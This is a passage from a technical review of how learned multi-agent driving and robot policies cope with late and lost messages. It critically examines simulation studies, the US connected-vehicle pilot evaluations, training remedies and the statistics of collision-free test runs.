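In Guo and colleagues' driving test, late messages changed what a car perceived. Other systems use messages more directly, to decide whether a car should brake, change lane or enter a junction. Researchers have trained policies for such decisions and tested them with late and lost messages, mostly in simulation. Thousands of vehicles have exchanged safety messages on public roads, but most of those messages only produced warnings for human drivers.

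### Small cars with late messages

Smith, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*, ran a learned policy on cars one tenth of full size. Each car has a laser scanner, a camera and a motion sensor, and broadcasts its position, velocity, orientation and intended action 10 times a second. The policy picks a manoeuvre, such as braking or changing lane. A safety filter then checks it with a control barrier function:

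h = gap to the car ahead − c × own speed − Δ

Here c is a time and Δ is a fixed distance, so a faster car has to leave a larger gap. In training, a car makes an emergency stop if the filter finds no safe manoeuvre. The function has no term for message age. Instead, Smith and colleagues trained three simulated cars with data that was one time step old. They added delays of up to 0.3 seconds to the messages on the real cars.

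On the real cars, the filter changed 18.7% of the policy's actions without communication and 11.4% with it, so the messages helped the policy choose safe actions. But late messages were also a common reason for the remaining interventions. The filter often intervened when a car with outdated information was quickly closing in on the one ahead, or when the car ahead had braked and the messages received so far did not show it. Presumably the filter could intervene because the laser scanner had detected the shrinking gap.

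The table shows the collisions on the real cars. The counts were the same on both test tracks, a three-lane road and a two-lane oval.

| Version | No obstacles | One obstacle | Two obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and messages | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Filter, no messages | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Messages, no filter | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The paper doesn't give the number of runs behind these counts, so they can't be converted to collision rates. The simulation results are easier to interpret because each version drove 50 test episodes. The full system had no collisions, and the version without the filter had 42. Even so, zero collisions in 50 episodes is compatible with a collision risk of up to about 6% per episode.

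Another simulated version collided 28 times even with the filter. Its label in the results table is "no communication delay", but it appears from the text to have had no communication at all, which would better explain the result. Either way, the filter did not prevent these collisions, although the paper presents it as a safety guarantee for each car.

The cars were also slow. Their target speed in training was 3.6 km/h, or 1 metre per second, so a position sent 0.3 seconds ago would be off by only about 0.3 metres.

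### Half the messages lost at a junction

The best evidence that a learned driving policy can tolerate a bad link comes from a simulated junction without traffic lights. Fan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SIGN-MAPPO*, sent 90 vehicles through it in each episode. Half were connected automated cars, and half had simulated human drivers and sent no messages. A roadside unit observed the human-driven vehicles and broadcast their positions. Every tenth of a second, the first connected car in each lane decides whether to go:

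1. It collects the latest record it has of each vehicle, and predicts from recent motion what the human drivers will do.
2. The learned policy turns this into a provisional "stop" or "go".
3. The car broadcasts this intention with a time stamp and collects the intentions of the others.
4. A hand-written rule ranks the "go" requests by waiting time, traffic on each approach and distance to the stop line. The car keeps its own "go" only if its path is clear of higher-ranked requests and of nearby human-driven vehicles.

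Sharing intentions between vehicles reduced collisions in tests by Fan and colleagues. In the main test, 0.10% of vehicles collided, or about 4 of 4,050 over 45 episodes. When vehicles did not share intentions, the rate rose to 1.22%, or about 49 vehicles.

The cars depend on messages about vehicle states in step 1 and about intentions in step 3. Fan and colleagues impaired one kind of message at a time.

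| Test | State messages | Intention messages |
|---|---|---|
| Late states | 30 to 180 ms late | Unchanged |
| Lost states | 10 to 50% lost | Unchanged |
| Late intentions | 60 ms late, 3% lost | 30 to 180 ms late, 1% lost |
| Lost intentions | 60 ms late, 3% lost | 30 ms late, 10 to 50% lost |

Collision rates stayed close to the reference in all four tests. Impairing state messages mainly made the cars take longer to cross, and impairing intention messages had little effect. But whenever one kind of message was badly impaired, the other still arrived nearly intact, whereas a blocked antenna or a congested channel would affect both.

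Losing half the intentions did so little harm because cars have time to revise their decisions. They start deciding 55 metres before the stop line, which takes 4 seconds to cover at 50 km/h, so they can revise a decision about 40 times. A receiver also keeps the last intention it got from each car. If every message is lost independently with probability 0.5, the last ten are all lost only 0.1% of the time. On the burst channel of Lott and Honary, the last ten are all lost about 13% of the time, even though the average loss rate is only 40%. Fan and colleagues impair each link independently and set only an average loss rate, so long runs of lost messages are rare in their tests.

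The simulation also simplifies delays shorter than its 100-millisecond step by randomly rounding them to zero or one full step. With a 30-millisecond delay, 30% of messages arrive a full step late and the rest arrive immediately.

The paper's way of reporting changes could hide a sizeable increase in collisions. It divides each change by the standard deviation between episodes, and with late intentions all changes were within about a third of a standard deviation. Because collisions are so rare, a change that small could still be large relative to the collision rate. If the four vehicles that collided in the main test were in two collisions in different episodes, the standard deviation is about 0.47 percentage points. A third of that is 0.16 points, so the collision rate could more than double and still count as nearly unchanged.

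Unpredictable drivers did far more damage than lost messages. In one test, 70% of the human drivers were aggressive, and every 12 to 22 seconds one of them did something abrupt, such as braking hard or changing lane. The collision rate rose to 8.42%, compared with 0.10% in equally heavy but calmer traffic. Keeping the last record works as long as vehicles continue roughly as before, and an abrupt manoeuvre makes that record misleading. Fan and colleagues did not combine such driving with heavier message loss, which would be the most informative test of safety. (All vehicles still completed the crossing in the 8.42% test, so the simulator evidently let vehicles drive on after a collision.)

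### How an assumed link decides the result

*SwarmDrive* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a car approaching an intersection where something blocks its view. Each car has a small language model that estimates how suitable each possible action is. These models were not trained together. If the car's own estimate is too uncertain, it requests estimates from nearby cars and averages those that arrive within 200 milliseconds, giving more weight to cars near the point of conflict.

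The simulation compares a car driving on its own with a car using either of two assumed radio links. An episode succeeds if it ends without a collision or another forced failure.

| Setting | Latency | Packet loss | Time per decision | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | – | – | 145.0 ms | 68.9% |
| Baseline link | 25 ms | 8% | 218.9 ms | 83.5% |
| "6G" link | 5 ms | 1.2% | 151.4 ms | 94.1% |

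The last two rows have the same cars and averaging rule, so the 10.6-point difference comes from the link settings. The "6G" link also has 20 times the bandwidth, but this should hardly matter for messages smaller than a kilobyte.

A separate test of packet loss helps show how much of the difference comes from loss and how much from latency. Success fell from 95.3% without loss to 90.6% at 10% loss and 76.9% at 40%. By interpolation, going from 1.2% to 8% loss lowers success by about 3 points. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from latency. Qiu and colleagues put the time available to react at 150 to 250 milliseconds, and the baseline link uses most of it.

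Qiu and colleagues describe the link values as calibrated assumptions and say that their results do not validate a real 6G system. Existing direct vehicle radio in Modena and Dresden was faster than the assumed "6G" link, while the C-V2X radios that Wu and colleagues tested under load were slower than the assumed baseline and lost packets almost five times as often. Channel traffic can therefore matter more than the generation of the radio.

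The simulation includes a simple version of this effect. Qiu and colleagues assumed that message loss rises with the number of cooperating cars, from 0.6% with two cars to 18.6% with eight. The success rate peaked at 92.6% with four cars and fell to 86.5% with eight, but the best team size depends on the assumed loss rates.

When no messages arrive, each car relies on its own estimate. The system keeps running, but this fallback fails in about 31% of episodes. A safer fallback would be to slow down until the car can see the road it is about to cross.

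### A following car without messages

Vehicles in a platoon drive close behind one another and broadcast their speed and acceleration. With cooperative adaptive cruise control, a follower uses these messages to brake almost as soon as the vehicle ahead does. Ordinary adaptive cruise control, the usual fallback when messages stop, relies on radar or similar sensors and reacts a little later, when the gap is already closing. Engineers normally design both controllers from equations of motion rather than training them.

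The fallback needs a longer gap. Suppose both vehicles drive at speed v, the leader brakes at rate b₁, and the follower starts braking after a delay τ at a weaker rate b₂. To avoid a collision, the follower needs a gap of at least

vτ + (v²/2) × (1/b₂ − 1/b₁)

The first term is the distance covered before the follower brakes. The second is the extra distance it needs because its brakes are weaker, and no message can remove it.

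At 25 metres per second (90 km/h), a follower that brakes at 6 metres per second squared behind a leader that brakes at 7 needs a gap of 12.4 metres if messages keep its reaction delay to 0.2 seconds. If it relies on radar and the delay is 0.6 seconds, it needs 22.4 metres. When the link fails, the follower therefore has to drop back by 10 metres. This takes ten seconds if it drives 1 metre per second slower than the leader, and for much of that time hard braking by the leader could cause a collision.

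Dropping back faster shortens the time in danger but forces the vehicles behind to brake harder. A designer can also use a longer gap from the start, but this gives up part of the benefit of the messages. Robust MADER's delay check involves a similar trade-off.

### Learned speed control on Interstate 24

In November 2022, the CIRCLES research consortium tested about 100 cars with automated speed control in traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. Some of the cars used controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The consortium wanted to smooth out stop-and-go waves, not to prevent crashes.

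A server sent the cars suggested speeds over the mobile phone network, based on traffic conditions further along the road. The cars did not coordinate by messaging each other, and each used its own sensors and cruise control to keep its distance from the vehicle in front. If a car had lost its connection, its speed advice would have become outdated, but it would still have detected the vehicle ahead. The test therefore shows that learned controllers can work in real traffic, but provides very little evidence about policies that need messages to avoid a collision.

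### Missing messages in the US pilots

Many more vehicles exchanged safety messages in three pilots that the US government selected in 2015. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program (2024 Update)* (2024), New York equipped about 3,000 vehicles, Tampa about 1,000 and Wyoming about 325. Vehicles broadcast their position and speed over DSRC, a Wi-Fi-based vehicle radio, and roadside units sent information such as traffic light states. Software warned the driver when this information met set criteria. None of the pilots used a learned driving policy, and the driver always decided how to respond.

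The pilots lost messages for reasons that the usual channel models leave out. In Wyoming, lorry trailers blocked the signal from antennas on the cab roof to the vehicles directly behind, which most need to know when the lorry brakes. Moving the antennas to the side mirrors reduced the problem.

In Tampa, an amateur radio operator's signal made the vehicle radios treat the channel as busy and wait to transmit. Data uploads fell by up to 50% in tests. The state transport department ordered the operator off the channel.

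In New York, tall buildings interfered with satellite positioning. The standard required a vehicle to stop transmitting if it lost its satellite fix, even if its radio still worked. Suppliers added motion sensors, map matching and position estimates from roadside units to fill gaps in positioning. In all three cases, the losses depended on where a vehicle was or what was near it, and could last much longer than a single packet.

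### False warnings in Tampa

Messages that arrived on time could still produce a false warning. The most detailed evidence comes from *Safety Impact Assessment of THEA Connected Vehicle Pilot Safety Applications*, by Lam, Chupp and colleagues (2022) at the Volpe Center, a government research centre that evaluated the pilots independently. Over 16 months, about 320 vehicles in Tampa received 8,073 warnings, and about 500 received none. Only 508 of these warnings came from communication between vehicles.

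The pilot also collected warnings in silent mode, in which the software records them without showing them to the driver. Lam and colleagues compared how drivers behaved after silent and visible warnings in similar situations. The table shows the results of this comparison and how many warnings were valid, meaning they matched the situation they were designed for.

| Warning | Valid | Effect on drivers |
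|---|---|---|
| Slow or stopped vehicle ahead | 33% | No significant difference |
| Hard braking ahead | 94% | Too few cases |
| Vehicle on a crossing path | 21% | Too few cases |
| Vehicle turning in front of a trolley | 20% | Too few cases |
| Pedestrian on a crossing | 56% (5 of 9) | No visible warnings to compare |
| Too fast on an exit ramp | About half | No significant difference |
| Wrong-way entry | At most 6% | No driver seen to change path |

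Many false warnings came from misjudging where the other vehicle was. The software could warn a driver about a vehicle on a bridge overhead or on a neighbouring road, because it did not account well enough for height and direction. Position errors also caused false warnings at the wrong-way ramp. Automatic checks ruled out 94% of the wrong-way warnings with usable data, and Lam and colleagues examined the remaining 359 by hand. In 288 of them the satellite-based position was off, and in 56 the heading was wrong. If no warning had both faults, that leaves 15, or about one in 400 of the total. This is close to the 14 drivers that the U.S. Department of Transportation counts as correctly warned.

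NHTSA, the US road safety agency, had found in an earlier trial that such systems gave valid warnings in real conflicts but also too many nuisance warnings in normal driving. The Tampa evaluation started from warnings the software had issued, so it couldn't count hazards that produced no warning.

### Did the warnings make driving safer?

The comparison of drivers in Tampa had little data on warnings between vehicles. For slow vehicles ahead, it compared 36 silent warnings with 27 visible ones. Samples of that size can reliably detect only large effects, of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. The exit-ramp warning had 232 silent and 352 visible cases, which was enough to detect effects about a third as large, but there was still no significant difference. This is fairly good evidence that the ramp warning had little effect on driving, although 79% of surveyed drivers called it helpful.

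Equipped vehicles also rarely met. On average, each spent 86.6 minutes of the whole trial in contact with another, or about 11 seconds a day. If a share p of vehicles has radios and vehicles meet at random, only p² of encounters are between two equipped vehicles. At 5%, that is one encounter in 400. Simulations in which every car communicates don't model the stage of deployment when few vehicles have radios.

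Public claims for the same pilot were much stronger. Automotive Fleet's *Tampa Pilot Project Proves Safety Value of Connected Vehicle Technologies* (2022) reported that the pilot had prevented 21 potential pedestrian crashes. Lam and colleagues counted nine pedestrian warnings in the 16 months they studied. Only one was valid and involved a potentially hazardous situation, and the driver did not see it because the system was in silent mode. The article covers nearly seven years, which may explain part of the difference. But the absence of a crash after a warning doesn't show that the warning prevented one, since most drivers would have stopped anyway.

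The Wyoming pilot had no silent warnings for comparison. In *Limited Analysis of the Wyoming Department of Transportation Connected Vehicle Pilot*, Chupp, Lam and Najm (2022) grouped 197,812 forward-collision records from four months into 490 separate events. For 28% of the events, the database had no messages from one or both vehicles, though this doesn't show whether the radio or the data collection failed. They judged 327 events valid because the vehicle was moving and closing in on the one ahead, but they didn't check the distance between the two or whether they were in the same lane.

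In 85% of these valid events, the driver slowed by at least 5 miles per hour within 10 seconds. Over 85% of the drivers who slowed did so within 3 seconds, or about 73% of all valid events. The U.S. Department of Transportation reports that 85% slowed within 3 seconds, which appears to mix the two figures. Drivers may also have slowed because they saw the vehicle ahead.

The vehicle was still closing in after 10 seconds in 70% of the valid events, and in 75 of the 78 events with closing speeds above 35 miles per hour. Two vehicles in the same lane would have to start more than 150 metres apart to close at that speed for 10 seconds without colliding. Some drivers must have been warned very early or changed lanes, and some warnings probably concerned a vehicle in another lane.

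New York reported the largest effects. Its red-light warning reduced red-light running by 41%, and its lane-change warning reduced unsafe lane changes by 46%. These results come from the city's own evaluation, described in *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program Phase 3* (Talas, Opie and colleagues, 2021). The evaluation compared silent and active warnings, which makes it stronger than a simple before-and-after study, but the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted traffic during the trial. A red-light warning is also easier for the network to support than most cooperative driving, because it needs only one equipped vehicle and the traffic light doesn't move.

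iMOVE Australia's *IVCP Safety Evaluation* (2022) describes a pilot in Ipswich, Australia, in which 90% of drivers received warnings for six months and none for another three, while the other 10% never received any. For most types of warning, drivers slowed down or changed speed more gently. These changes suggest safer driving but do not show that crashes fell.

In December 2020, the US communications regulator decided to phase out DSRC, the radio used in the US pilots, and Wyoming began replacing its devices with C-V2X. The pilots' lessons about blocked antennas and wrong positions still apply to the new radios, but their delay and message loss must be measured separately.

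## Does training with impaired communication solve the problem?

Smith and colleagues trained small cars with slightly old messages before the cars drove with late ones. Many researchers similarly reason that if policies trained with perfect links fail on bad ones, agents should train on bad links. Others teach agents how long to wait, what to send, or how to manage without messages. Most tests of these remedies measure task performance in simulation, so they provide more evidence about usefulness than about safety.

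### Training on bad links

The simplest remedy is to have the simulator randomly delay or delete messages during training, without changing the learning algorithm. Purves and Liò did this for a single agent, with delays averaging 30 milliseconds and 2% message loss, based on pilot measurements of real Wi-Fi. The performance gap between simulation and a real network shrank to about a quarter of its size in a pole-balancing task and to about a third in a grid task, but training ran at half the speed.

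Variable delay and loss did more harm than constant delay, and there is a theoretical reason for this. If every observation is exactly k steps late, an agent that also remembers its last k actions has all the information it can use. However, it has more situations to learn, up to 5³ = 125 times as many with five actions and a delay of three steps. If the delay is random, remembering recent actions is not enough, and the agent may need its whole history.

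For teams, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* compares several kinds of training. A "prior" here is an assumption about which links will fail, and the simplest one drops each message with a fixed probability. The paper's own method, CC-MADDPG, also changes the reward:

new reward = r + α × I(arrived messages; actions) − β × I(lost messages; actions)

I is mutual information, which measures how much a message reveals about the receiver's action. Agents earn extra reward for acting on messages that arrive and lose reward if their actions depend on messages that fail. The table shows average scores in the chase game.

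| Training | Perfect channel | Harshest distance limit |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect links | 75.9 | 1.5 |
| 20% of messages dropped | 70.3 | 68.7 |
| 80% of messages dropped | 72.1 | 71.4 |
| 20% dropped, with the new reward | 134.7 | 138.0 |

Dropping messages in training prevented the collapse, and the new reward nearly doubled the score. But the scores in the last three rows are almost the same whether all messages arrive or hardly any do, so these agents may have learned to do without messages. *UC-PSRO* (2026) reports that agents in simulated swarms, trained with rising message loss, even succeeded more often as more messages were lost in testing. It suggests that training pushed each agent to act more decisively on its own, and that this would have helped even on a good link. Such independence is useful if an agent's own sensors are good enough, but a car that has learned to ignore messages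 will also ignore one about a vehicle it can't see.

Training on the distance-limited channel used in the test worked better than training with 20% of messages dropped at random. CC-MADDPG's score improved in all six comparisons, for example from −127.6 to −98.0 in a task where agents spread out to cover landmarks. Designers can only train this way if they know the real channel in advance, and the comparison doesn't show how the resulting policies perform on other channels.

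Heavy message loss in training can also lower scores on good links. In one task, agents trained with 80% loss scored 38.0 when tested on perfect links, while agents trained on perfect links scored 51.0. In the chase game the difference was only 3.8 points. Scores vary so much between episodes that the size of this drop is uncertain.

### Learning how long to wait

*DACOM* (Yuan, Chung and colleagues, 2023) trains agents to choose how long to wait for messages. A small network in each agent sets the waiting time, and the agent can use stored older messages. During training, the critic evaluates the waiting time together with the action, so waiting is worthwhile only if the messages are worth more than the lost time.

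Waiting for every message slows agents down because the slowest message determines the delay. If each of five messages independently has a 90% chance of arriving within 50 milliseconds, the chance that all five do is only 59%.

Yuan and colleagues tested average delays of 10 to 90% of the time between decisions. In a chase game, methods designed for instant messages did fairly well with short delays, but with long ones they did worse than agents that did not communicate. DACOM did better than the other methods until the average delay exceeded about 70% of the time between decisions, when it only matched the agents that did not communicate. Some of the other methods collect messages at a central point, so information makes two trips. Yuan and colleagues gave these methods a total delay of less than twice the average, which if anything favoured them.

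Another experiment used four simulated cars at an intersection, with an average delay of 10% of a step. DACOM's cars collided less often than those of most other methods. Cars using a method called ATOC collided even less, but fewer of them reached their destinations in time. Cars without communication arrived more often but also collided more. The collision rates were roughly 5 to 15%, so none of these policies was close to safe. Training combined collisions and arrivals in one reward, so faster crossings could offset some collisions.

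### Giving important messages priority

DACOM takes the delays on each link as given. Zhang, Sun and colleagues, in *VIL2C*, presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, instead shorten the delay of the messages that matter most. They define the value of a message as

D(action probabilities with the message ‖ action probabilities without it) / latency

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the message changes nothing and grows as the two sets of probabilities differ more. At equal latency, a message that raises the probability of braking from 10% to 90% is worth nearly 90 times as much as one that raises it from 50% to 60%.

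Each sender divides its bandwidth and transmission power among its receivers to maximize the total value. It can't determine beforehand how a message will affect a receiver, so a neural network learns the division during training, when the simulator has every agent's information. The receiver recalculates its action probabilities after each message. It continues its previous action while it waits, and stops waiting once the entropy of the probabilities is low enough, meaning one action clearly stands out, or when a maximum waiting time is up.

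In a chase game, VIL2C scored almost as well as agents whose messages arrived instantly. Two other communication methods did worse than agents that didn't communicate, which supports the earlier finding by Yuan and colleagues. In StarCraft, Zhang and colleagues removed each half of the method in turn and measured the win rate.

| Opposing units | Full method | No early end to waiting | No priority for important messages |
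|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 55% | 35% | 28% |
| Protoss | 42% | 32% | 26% |
| Zerg | 48% | 28% | 41% |

Both halves seem to help, although each win rate is an average over 32 games, so ten percentage points is only about three games.

The rule for ending the wait could be dangerous in traffic, because a car's policy can be wrongly confident that a junction is clear just before a message about a hidden vehicle arrives. VIL2C also leaves out congestion, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Each sender has its own bandwidth to divide, so one agent's messages never delay another's. On ordinary Wi-Fi, where devices take turns on one channel, a robot could put its most important message first but would still have to wait its turn to send it.

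### Small messages without a weak policy

In many designs, the vector an agent sends is also the one its policy uses to choose an action, so shortening the message from 64 numbers to four also leaves the policy with only four numbers describing the agent's own situation. *Decoupling Communication from Policy* (Canesse, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) presents SLIM, a method that uses a different vector for each purpose. One encoder turns the agent's observation into a long vector, and a second compresses that vector into a short message for the other agents. The policy combines the agent's full vector with a summary of the messages the agent has received.

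To compare methods fairly, Canesse and colleagues give each the same communication budget β:

σ × k × d ≤ β

Here σ is the share of the team that receives an agent's messages, k is the number of exchanges per step, and d is the number of values in a message. A method that needs two exchanges per step therefore has to halve the length of its messages. The table shows the results for a generous budget of 64.

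| Task | SLIM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a prey, medium difficulty (steps needed) | 12.6 | 14.1 |
| Crossing a junction, easy (success rate) | 99.3% | 85.8% |
| Crossing a junction, medium (success rate) | 97.2% | 96.0% |
| Reaching separate goals, 4 agents (reward) | 0.81 | 0.64 |

With 20 agents in the last task, SLIM scored 0.95 and TarMAC, the only other method tested at that size, scored 0.02. SLIM also performed nearly as well with smaller messages. It took 13.1 steps to find the prey with eight numbers per message, half a step more than with 64. Its performance in the junction task fell slightly at the smallest budgets, while most other methods got much worse.

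These results show that a policy can perform well with small messages, but Canesse and colleagues left out latency, packet loss and contention, so the results don't show that it would work over a bad link. In the junction and goal tasks the agents can't see each other, so an agent whose message got lost would be invisible to the others. Canesse and colleagues also trained a new policy for each budget, so it is unclear what happens if a link slows down during a mission. At four bytes per number, a message of 64 numbers takes 256 bytes and a message of eight takes 32. Either fits in a single Wi-Fi packet, so the saving matters most on very slow links, such as those underwater.

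Agents can also learn to send fewer messages. On one StarCraft map, *MUTE* (2026) reports a win rate of about 90% with nearly 80% of messages removed, while other methods' win rates fell sharply once 20 to 30% were removed. But MUTE seems to choose which messages to keep, and a radio link can lose the most important one. Agents could instead send every message twice, but this uses more bandwidth and helps much less when several messages in a row are lost.

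### Acting when nothing arrives

An agent that stops receiving messages can try to predict them. Hu and colleagues built Herald, an add-on that does this for teams already trained on perfect links. At each receiver, a neural network tracks how every teammate's messages change over time. It replaces a missing message with a prediction and estimates how reliable the prediction is. The original policy stays unchanged, so the team doesn't need retraining. On a clean link, Herald passes every message through, so performance doesn't drop.

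In StarCraft, a team using Herald kept 92.1% of its ideal win rate when 90% of packets were lost. If those losses are independent, a run of lost messages lasts ten steps on average. Hu and colleagues also found that Herald worked at loss rates it wasn't trained on and on channels where losses came in bursts. Prediction is easier in this setting because all the agents run the same policy, whereas a robot working around people would not share a policy with them.

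Agents can also continue with an old plan when messages stop. The agents in *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) do this, and can adjust the plan using their own observations. Their performance fell gradually as more messages were lost. In the example with 95% loss, only one agent completed the task, and the paper attributes this to the agents' deliberately limited view of their surroundings.

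Agents can even learn to stop communicating. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes "tacit" training, which starts with messages and gradually removes them. The agents then coordinate by observing one another and do about as well as before. This works only if their movements are related, because otherwise the agents can't infer anything from what they observe.

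Training can't replace information that an agent doesn't have. Suppose a car approaches a blind corner and no message arrives. If its observations are the same whether or not a lorry is coming, its policy must produce the same response in both cases. Training can make that response cautious, but the car will then also slow down when the road is empty.

A policy trained only to maximize reward may not be cautious enough. Let s be the probability that a lorry is coming when no message arrives, C the penalty for a collision and T the reward for not slowing down. If driving on would always end in a collision when a lorry is there, the policy earns more on average by driving on whenever

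s × C < T

With a penalty 100 times the reward, the policy drives on if the risk is below 1%. A larger penalty lowers this threshold but doesn't remove it. The policy also learns to estimate this risk in its training simulator, where silence may be a much better sign of an empty road than on a real network.

### A warehouse with 100 robots

Sun, Xu and Malikopoulos (2026), in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss*, combine prediction with a safety filter. They simulate 20 to 100 robots on a warehouse grid, divided into four groups. Each group has a coordinator that always knows where its own robots are, but messages between groups are lost with a probability of 20, 40 or 60%. In each step, a coordinator does the following:

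1. It predicts the contents of any missing messages from those it received earlier.
2. A learned policy condenses the information about other groups into one of a limited number of signals.
3. A second policy uses this signal to propose a move for each robot in the group: up, down, left, right or wait.
4. The safety filter lists every square that robots from other groups could reach in the next step. It then looks for the smallest change to the proposed moves that avoids all these squares and any collision within the group. If it finds none within its search limits, the whole group waits.

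The table shows the safety results, which cover only 20% loss. The last column is calculated from the correction rate.

| Robots | Collision rate | Moves changed by the filter | Changed moves per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0% | 3.45% | 1.4 |
| 60 | 0% | 5.48% | 3.3 |
| 80 | 0% | 7.90% | 6.3 |
| 90 | 0% | 6.54% | 5.9 |
| 100 | 0% | 7.34% | 7.3 |

With 100 robots, the filter changed an average of 7.3 moves per step, although Sun and colleagues describe these corrections as limited. Safety therefore depended heavily on the filter rather than on the learned policy. Many of the changes probably came from whole groups stopping. The search can change at most two moves per group, or eight in total. If the search alone had made 7.3 changes per step, and the groups were equal in size, most searches would have tried over 100 combinations, but the reported average is 25.

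Each row is based on 100 episodes. Even with no collisions, up to about 3% of episodes could have one in the long run.

For loss rates of 40% and 60%, Sun and colleagues report how many robots in teams of 40 and 60 reached their goals, but not the collision or correction rates. Their method did better than IC3Net, an older communication method, at every loss rate.

They also trained a separate set of policies for each loss rate and tested it at that same rate. The results therefore show that a team can prepare for a known loss rate, but not what happens if the rate is unexpectedly high. There is reason to expect worse performance, because long gaps become much more common as the loss rate rises. If losses are independent, the chance that a lost message is followed by at least two more losses is 4% at a loss rate of 20%, but 36% at 60%. A predictor trained at the lower rate would have encountered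 few such gaps. Running the 20% policies at 60% loss would be a simple test.

The safety proof has a similar weakness. It requires the filter to have the exact current positions of robots in other groups, and Sun and colleagues note that safety under message loss depends on the accuracy of the predictions. If a robot's predicted position is wrong by one square, that robot may move to a square that isn't on the filter's list. A safer filter would list every square the robot could have reached since its last message. On an open floor, this means 5 squares with no lost messages, 13 after one lost message, 25 after two and 41 after three. The robots would then have to stop more often.

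Sun and colleagues also make the generous assumption that links within groups are perfect. They assign robots to groups regardless of location, so members of one group may be at opposite ends of the building. If the coordinators reach their robots by radio, those links would lose messages too.

### Can varied training cover an unknown network?

Supporters of this approach can reply that a designer doesn't need to know the real network if training includes enough variety, because the real network should then look like another variation. This technique, called domain randomization, has worked well for differences in physics between simulation and reality. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, racing drones trained with random command delays of up to 40 milliseconds, along with variations in mass, drag and thrust, then flew on real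 hardware without retraining. However, those delays affected each drone's own commands, not messages between drones.

The best evidence for communication comes from QNet, which Agarwal and colleagues trained only on varied simulated networks. In the Wi-Fi tests, each agent estimated the position of a simulated vehicle and could request a new measurement from a server up to ten times a second. The table compares QNet's average error with that of agents that request a measurement at every opportunity.

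| Agents sharing the Wi-Fi network | Always ask | QNet |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 m | 1.0 m |
| 25 | 1.3 m | 1.3 m |
| 30 | 2.4 m | 1.5 m |
| 40 | 3.7 m | 2.0 m |
| 50 | 31.3 m | 25.0 m |

QNet did better than always querying on busy networks and worse on the quietest one, where limiting queries was unnecessary. The results were similar when Agarwal and colleagues replayed recordings of 4G networks in New York and Ghent. QNet's error on slow links was 1.8 metres, compared with 3.0 metres for always querying, which was slightly better on faster links.

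So the policy transferred to networks it had not encountered in training, though the conditions on them were not entirely new. If each simulated step represents a tenth of a second, a request in the training simulator took between 0.1 and 2 seconds to process on average, not counting time in the queue. Delays on the real Wi-Fi network ranged from about 10 milliseconds to 2 seconds, so the training range covered most of what the agents later experienced.

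Training on varied networks was not enough either, because a single model trained over the whole range sent requests at about the same rate on good and bad networks. Agarwal and colleagues therefore trained three models, one each for slow, medium and fast networks. At each decision, the agent takes the action with the highest value predicted by any of the three.

A policy can also do better than the alternative and still be unsafe. With 50 agents, QNet reduced the error by a fifth, but an error of 25 metres would be too large for avoiding collisions. Even if a policy did well across the whole training range, there would be no guaranteed limit on its error outside that range, or in rare cases within it. Robots that need such a limit still need a rule that doesn't depend on the learned policy, such as stopping when their information about a neighbour is too old.

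## What must a test show before a safety claim carries over?

A stopping rule may make a team of robots safer than training alone, but researchers still have to test whether it works on the network the team will use. *ConvoyNext* (2025), which presents a testbed for cooperative driving, divides tests into four styles: simulation, tests with the real software, tests with some real hardware, and tests with real vehicles. Each balances realism and cost differently. A finer division helps when testing communication, because a test can combine real robots with a simulated network or simulated robots with a real network.

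### Six kinds of test

| Test | What it can establish | A failure it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Injected delay and loss | At what delay or loss rate the policy starts to fail | The team's own messages congest the channel |
| Replay of recorded link traces | Whether the policy copes with the timing of losses on one real link | A robot takes a new route and loses its signal there |
| Co-simulation | How movement, message traffic and loss affect one another | A blocked antenna or bad default setting that nobody modelled |
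| Robots on a shared router | Whether the policy works with real motion, clocks and software | A direct link breaks when a wall comes between two robots |
| Robots on their own radios | Whether the team copes with direct links at the test site | A stranger's transmitter interferes at another site |
| Field operation | How often failures happen in real use | A rare combination of events that has not happened yet |

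*Scenario-based System Testing for Distributed Robotics Applications* (2026) describes the two ends of this range. The first phase of testing uses no robot hardware, and shared variables or procedure calls can replace the radio. In the final phase, for a salvage mission, the robots, the command centre and the radio or satellite link are all real, and only the people who start the mission are simulated.

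A recorded trace contains real bursts but, like a fixed loss rate, doesn't respond to the robots' own traffic. The test equipment can also add delay. *Trace-driven Path Emulation of Satellite Networks using Hypatia* (2025) ran real software over traces from a satellite simulator and found that software queues increased round-trip times. The extra delay was mostly constant, so shifting the delays in the traces corrected for it.

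Tests that mix real and simulated parts can also be useful. In *TeleSim* (2025), a person steers a real robot arm while watching video that has passed through a simulated network. Golmohammadi and colleagues did the reverse, using simulated robots and working 5G software. With a simulated network, researchers can test every version of a policy on the same minute of poor network conditions, which a real radio will never repeat exactly.

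For the same reason, the later tests in the table don't replace the earlier ones. On a real network, researchers have to wait for a long delay to occur, but in the earlier tests they can inject one just before two robots meet, for instance.

### What a run without collisions proves

Suppose each trial ends in a collision with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of no collisions in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

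p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 100 simulated runs without a collision, the collision rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. For Robust MADER's 17 real flights without a collision, the upper limit is 16%. A planner that collided in one flight out of eight would have about a 10% chance of completing 17 flights without a collision. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a collision, or about 4,750 if one collision occurs.

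The bound also applies only to the conditions of the trials. A hundred simulations with a fixed delay give a bound on the collision rate only for that simulator and that delay.

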